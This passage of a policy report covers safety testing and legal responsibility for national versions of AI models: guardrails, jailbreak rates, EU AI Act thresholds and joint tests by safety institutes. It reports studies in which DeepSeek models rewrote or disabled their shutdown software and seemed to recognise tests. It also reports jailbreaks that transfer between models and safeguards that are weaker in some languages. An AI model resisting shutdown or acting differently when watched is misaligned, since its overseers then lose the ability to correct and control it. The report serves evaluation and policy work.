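Filters can stop many harmful answers that a model's training does not prevent. In January 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to block help with weapons and tested them with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

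Concordia AI measured a similar but smaller benefit for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When attackers adapted their methods to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. DeepSeek's additional guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. DeepSeek paid for the study, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings.

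The guardrails also affected behaviour that no government had asked DeepSeek to censor. In a test of whether the model would allow itself to be shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advises caution because the model often seemed to recognise such tests, so it might behave differently in normal use.

A clear instruction may have an even larger effect. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI found that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. Here too, the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested. An operator can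 add such an instruction quickly, but only after recognizing the problem.

Political content is harder to filter than weapons content, because the recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in every context, while the name of a banned movement can appear in a manifesto, a court judgment or a schoolchild's essay. Even small error rates matter. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is a request for banned political content, and that a filter catches 95 percent of those requests but also blocks 1 percent of harmless messages. In a million messages, it would block 950 banned requests and 9,990 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten blocked messages would be harmless.

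China's limits on refusals would not prevent this, because a filter with a 1 percent error rate is well within the permitted 5 percent. To make the two numbers equal in this example, the developer would have to reduce the error rate on harmless messages to about 0.1 percent. Anthropic's figures suggest that this is difficult but possible for a narrow subject.

Adding a political filter shouldn't weaken a model's other safeguards, as long as the operator keeps the original safety filters running. A careless operator might replace them, or give the model a standing instruction that conflicts with them. An auditor would need to test the complete national service, because a good result for the global version might not apply to it.

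Concordia AI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without guardrails, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it that way. DeepSeek changed its release policy a week after that study. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will now require separate approval for online service and for the release of weights, so a model that is safe enough for its own app will not automatically qualify for download. A country that plans to build its next national fork on DeepSeek may be able to use the most capable model only through DeepSeek's servers.

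## Who tests and answers for each national version

A safety result applies only to the version that testers examined. When a country retrains a model or adds its own instructions and filters, someone has to decide which tests to repeat, and someone has to answer for the new version if it helps a user do harm.

### How much testing 20 national versions need

Suppose 20 countries each want their own version of a leading model. *Dangerous-capability tests* check whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack without safeguards. *Safeguard tests* check whether the complete service refuses such requests, even when a tester tries to trick it. *Behaviour tests* cover other conduct, such as whether the model writes worse code for a disfavoured region, resists shutdown, or tells users when it has left something out, as OpenAI promises.

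Suppose a full round of tests takes 30 person-weeks for dangerous capabilities, 10 for safeguards and 5 for behaviour. These numbers are invented, but the comparison depends mostly on which tests the developers can skip.

| Person-weeks | 20 overlays | 20 forks | 20 separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests of the shared base | 45 | 45 | No shared base |
| Dangerous capabilities, per version | 0 | 6 (short check) | 30 |
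| Safeguards, per version | 3 (check in the local language) | 10 | 10 |
| Behaviour, per version | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total for one round | 205 | 465 | 900 |

An overlay does not change the model's weights, so the results on dangerous capabilities apply in every country. The exception is an overlay that gives the model new tools, such as access to a government database, because tools can change what the model can do. A fork needs the full safeguard tests because retraining can weaken refusals, as the comparison of Llama with its Thai and Nordic forks suggested.

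Forks save testing work only if a short capability check is enough. A fork that has learned Welsh law is unlikely to have learned virology. But most of the training text for Jupiter-N, the Welsh fork, taught it to carry out tasks on a computer, which might also make it better at hacking. If every fork needed the full capability tests, the total would rise to 945 person-weeks, slightly more than for separate models. France's evaluation institute recommends starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if those show a warning sign, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

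Frequent releases also add to the workload. If the base were released four times a year, the forks would take 1,860 person-weeks, while 20 separate models each released once a year would take 900. Updating the forks only once a year would cut the total to 600, including all four tests of the base, but would keep older models in use for longer.

Translating tests and judging answers in each language is hard to avoid on any path. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government safety institutes used 699 English test prompts. At three minutes a reply, a native speaker would need about 35 hours to judge one model's answers in one language, after someone had translated the prompts and checked the translation. Testers can reuse the translation for the next release, and countries with a common language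 can share it.

Local law limits that sharing. Canada's institute tested models in Cantonese and judged the answers by Canadian rules. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but it was useless because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

### Who is responsible for a modified model in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the *provider* of a general-purpose model is usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

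The European Commission (2025) set out in guidelines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. As a rough test, it does so if

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

where C is the computing used for training. Computing is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Someone who retrained all the weights of a model that had learned from 15 trillion tokens would therefore cross the line at about 5 trillion, which is probably more text than anyone has collected in Thai. The Welsh fork comes nowhere near it.

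If the modifier can't find out or estimate C(original), the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a fork of a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other fork. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 calculations to train. A company that knows this becomes the provider if its modification takes more than 2 × 10^24 calculations. For a company that doesn't know, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22, which is 60 times lower. If a base developer keeps its training figures secret, a small national programme can therefore become legally responsible for a modest change.

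The table shows who answers for each kind of national version on the EU market.

| National version | Who answers for the model |
|---|---|
| Overlay | The base model's developer; a separate company that builds the service may answer for the service |
| Vendor-held fork | The base model's developer |
| Independent fork, a third or less | Normally nobody new; the original developer still answers for the original |
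| Independent fork, more than a third | The fork's maker |
| Separately trained model | Its developer |

The rule for vendor-held forks comes from the Commission's view that any later training by or for the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. The law firm Orrick (2025), in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, likewise concludes that the one-third threshold never applies to the original developer. If OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT for Estonian schools, it would remain responsible for the result. These rules cover models on the EU market, so a version that only officials in the United Arab Emirates used would probably fall outside them.

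Sometimes a government trains a fork through the vendor's interface without receiving the weights. The Commission would then decide case by case who had modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

Modifiers that cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and the new training data. If the base model poses systemic risk, they also take on the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission believes the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change affects the risk.

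Most independent forks use too little computing to reach the one-third threshold, but the experiments with ordinary fine-tuning data showed that safeguards can fail after very little computing. In principle, the European Commission could still act against a small modification, since the underlying test in its guidelines is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with meeting the one-third threshold.

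Under Russian law, a company can count as the developer of a model if it has changed the model's essential characteristics, however little computing that took. Yandex could therefore present its Alice model in Russia as its own work. Under EU law, however, Yandex would probably not count as the provider, because starting from Qwen's weights apparently saved it about nine-tenths of the training.

The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the Digital Omnibus, the July amendment to the AI Act, and lists no change to the rule. The law firm gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, so a later revision is possible, but it doesn't mention a new threshold for modifiers. The fixed thresholds may be more likely to change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports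 that in April the Commission had not committed to updating the 10^25 figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Raising that figure to 10^26 would also raise the substitute threshold for forks of systemic-risk models tenfold.

The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office had previously relied mainly on technical talks with companies and plans to use formal powers when talks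 fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### Whether safety frameworks cover national forks

Many large developers publish a *safety framework*, a document that explains how they look for severe risks and what they will do about them. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice must have one. It must say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the system works, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Because a vendor-held fork legally counts as the same model, the framework should cover any fork the developer offers in the EU, but it need not require a full set of tests for each one.

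OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 left the company room to judge whether a national version needed new tests. It applied to every frontier model OpenAI planned to release, to updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and to changes in deployment that meant earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. A version for the United Arab Emirates that spoke better Arabic and avoided some political subjects might meet none of these conditions. OpenAI would then rely on its tests of the global model unless it decided that the retraining had affected the safeguards.

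Few national developers appear on early lists of companies with published frontier safety frameworks. In 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 such companies, including South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42. Others may have published one since, because the EU's duties for providers began that August. The CNAS index lists about 63 government-backed projects that make or adapt models. Many of those models are too small to pose the dangers these frameworks address, so the lack of a framework is most worrying for forks of the strongest open-weight models.

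### What the safety institutes have tested together

Government institutes can check developers' results. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, representing Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia, whose value mandates would do most to create national versions, are not members.

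The network has published three joint exercises, beginning with a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, was the ten-language test that found safeguards slightly weaker outside English. Singapore's institute ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on requests about privacy, copyright, and violent and non-violent crime, and on jailbreaks. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

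On average, native speakers judged 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Jailbreaks were the biggest weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

The institutes also tested whether another AI model could replace the human judges. Its ratings differed from theirs on 18.9 percent of Japanese replies and 15 percent of Telugu ones, and on more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages. It often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Vij and colleagues note that the tested models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem impolite. A regulator that counts refusals by searching for set phrases could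 miss many of these indirect refusals.

The latest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that two models each attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in every language, while Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. The exercise covered nine languages, with Hindi replacing Malay and Cantonese. The stronger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one 14 to 35 percent.

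An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or misusing a tool, so these rates may be less alarming than they look. Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. English had no consistent advantage. AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of the tasks, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports no sign of a fourth published exercise by November 2026. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents.

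Both of the larger exercises tested the same models in many languages, which provides the information a country with an overlay needs. Neither compared a national fork with its base model. The network could do so with its existing prompts, for example by testing Llama alongside the Thai fork or Qwen alongside Singapore's SEA-LION.

### One shared model or many national ones

Supporters of a shared base argue that it lets the best testers concentrate on one set of weights. The joint exercises support this, because a few institutes did most of the technical work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any exercise, although the records don't show whether they wanted to run models.

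More computing power alone would not spread this ability to other countries. In a study of fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, while researchers in Barcelona designed the evaluation and ran it on a single consumer graphics chip. The African hospitals mainly lacked expertise and a say in the design. If 20 countries each trained their own model, many would probably struggle to find people to test it, though nobody has measured how far national models stretch the supply of testers.

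Concentrated testing can also overlook local dangers. Kenya's institute added regional risks to the agent exercise by writing ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But the lead institutes supplied the scoring tools, which worked worst in languages such as Kiswahili. A country that holds a model's weights can run its own tests without asking a vendor for access, whether the model is a shared open-weight base or one trained separately.

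The main argument against a shared base is that one flaw can reach every country at once. The change to Grok's standing instructions that led to its offensive posts spread this way, and xAI's correction spread just as fast. With independent forks, the maker of each fork has to notice a flaw in the base and repair its own copy.

Separate training gives less protection than one might expect, because different models often fail in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Large, accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Attackers can exploit such similarities. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that jailbreaks they developed on small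 open-weight models also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though rarely on Claude 2.

Also, models told to answer as French people still had an American slant, which is evidence that a company's values can remain in its model when the model is used abroad. More national models would not necessarily fix this, because their makers may copy the same training data. A user who can choose between several models at least has a way to notice the bias of any one.

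Pressure from one government is the best-documented risk, because the American order of June 2026 cut off two of Anthropic's models worldwide. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the companies' "sovereign" products remain exposed to American jurisdiction. A national model reduces this exposure but doesn't end it. Nvidia has led or supported the building of AI data centres in at least 25 countries, and its most advanced chips are subject to American export controls.

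The claim that many national models would add to competitive pressure has the weakest support. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, mathematically models developers who compete to be first and can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, adding competitors can make a disaster more likely. But it assumes that the first developer to succeed gains enormous power, which may be true of the race between OpenAI and Anthropic but not of a university adapting Llama to Thai.

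South Korea's competition would be a better place to look for such pressure, because it regularly eliminates teams based partly on their benchmark scores. If teams cut their safety testing short as each deadline approached, their records would show it.
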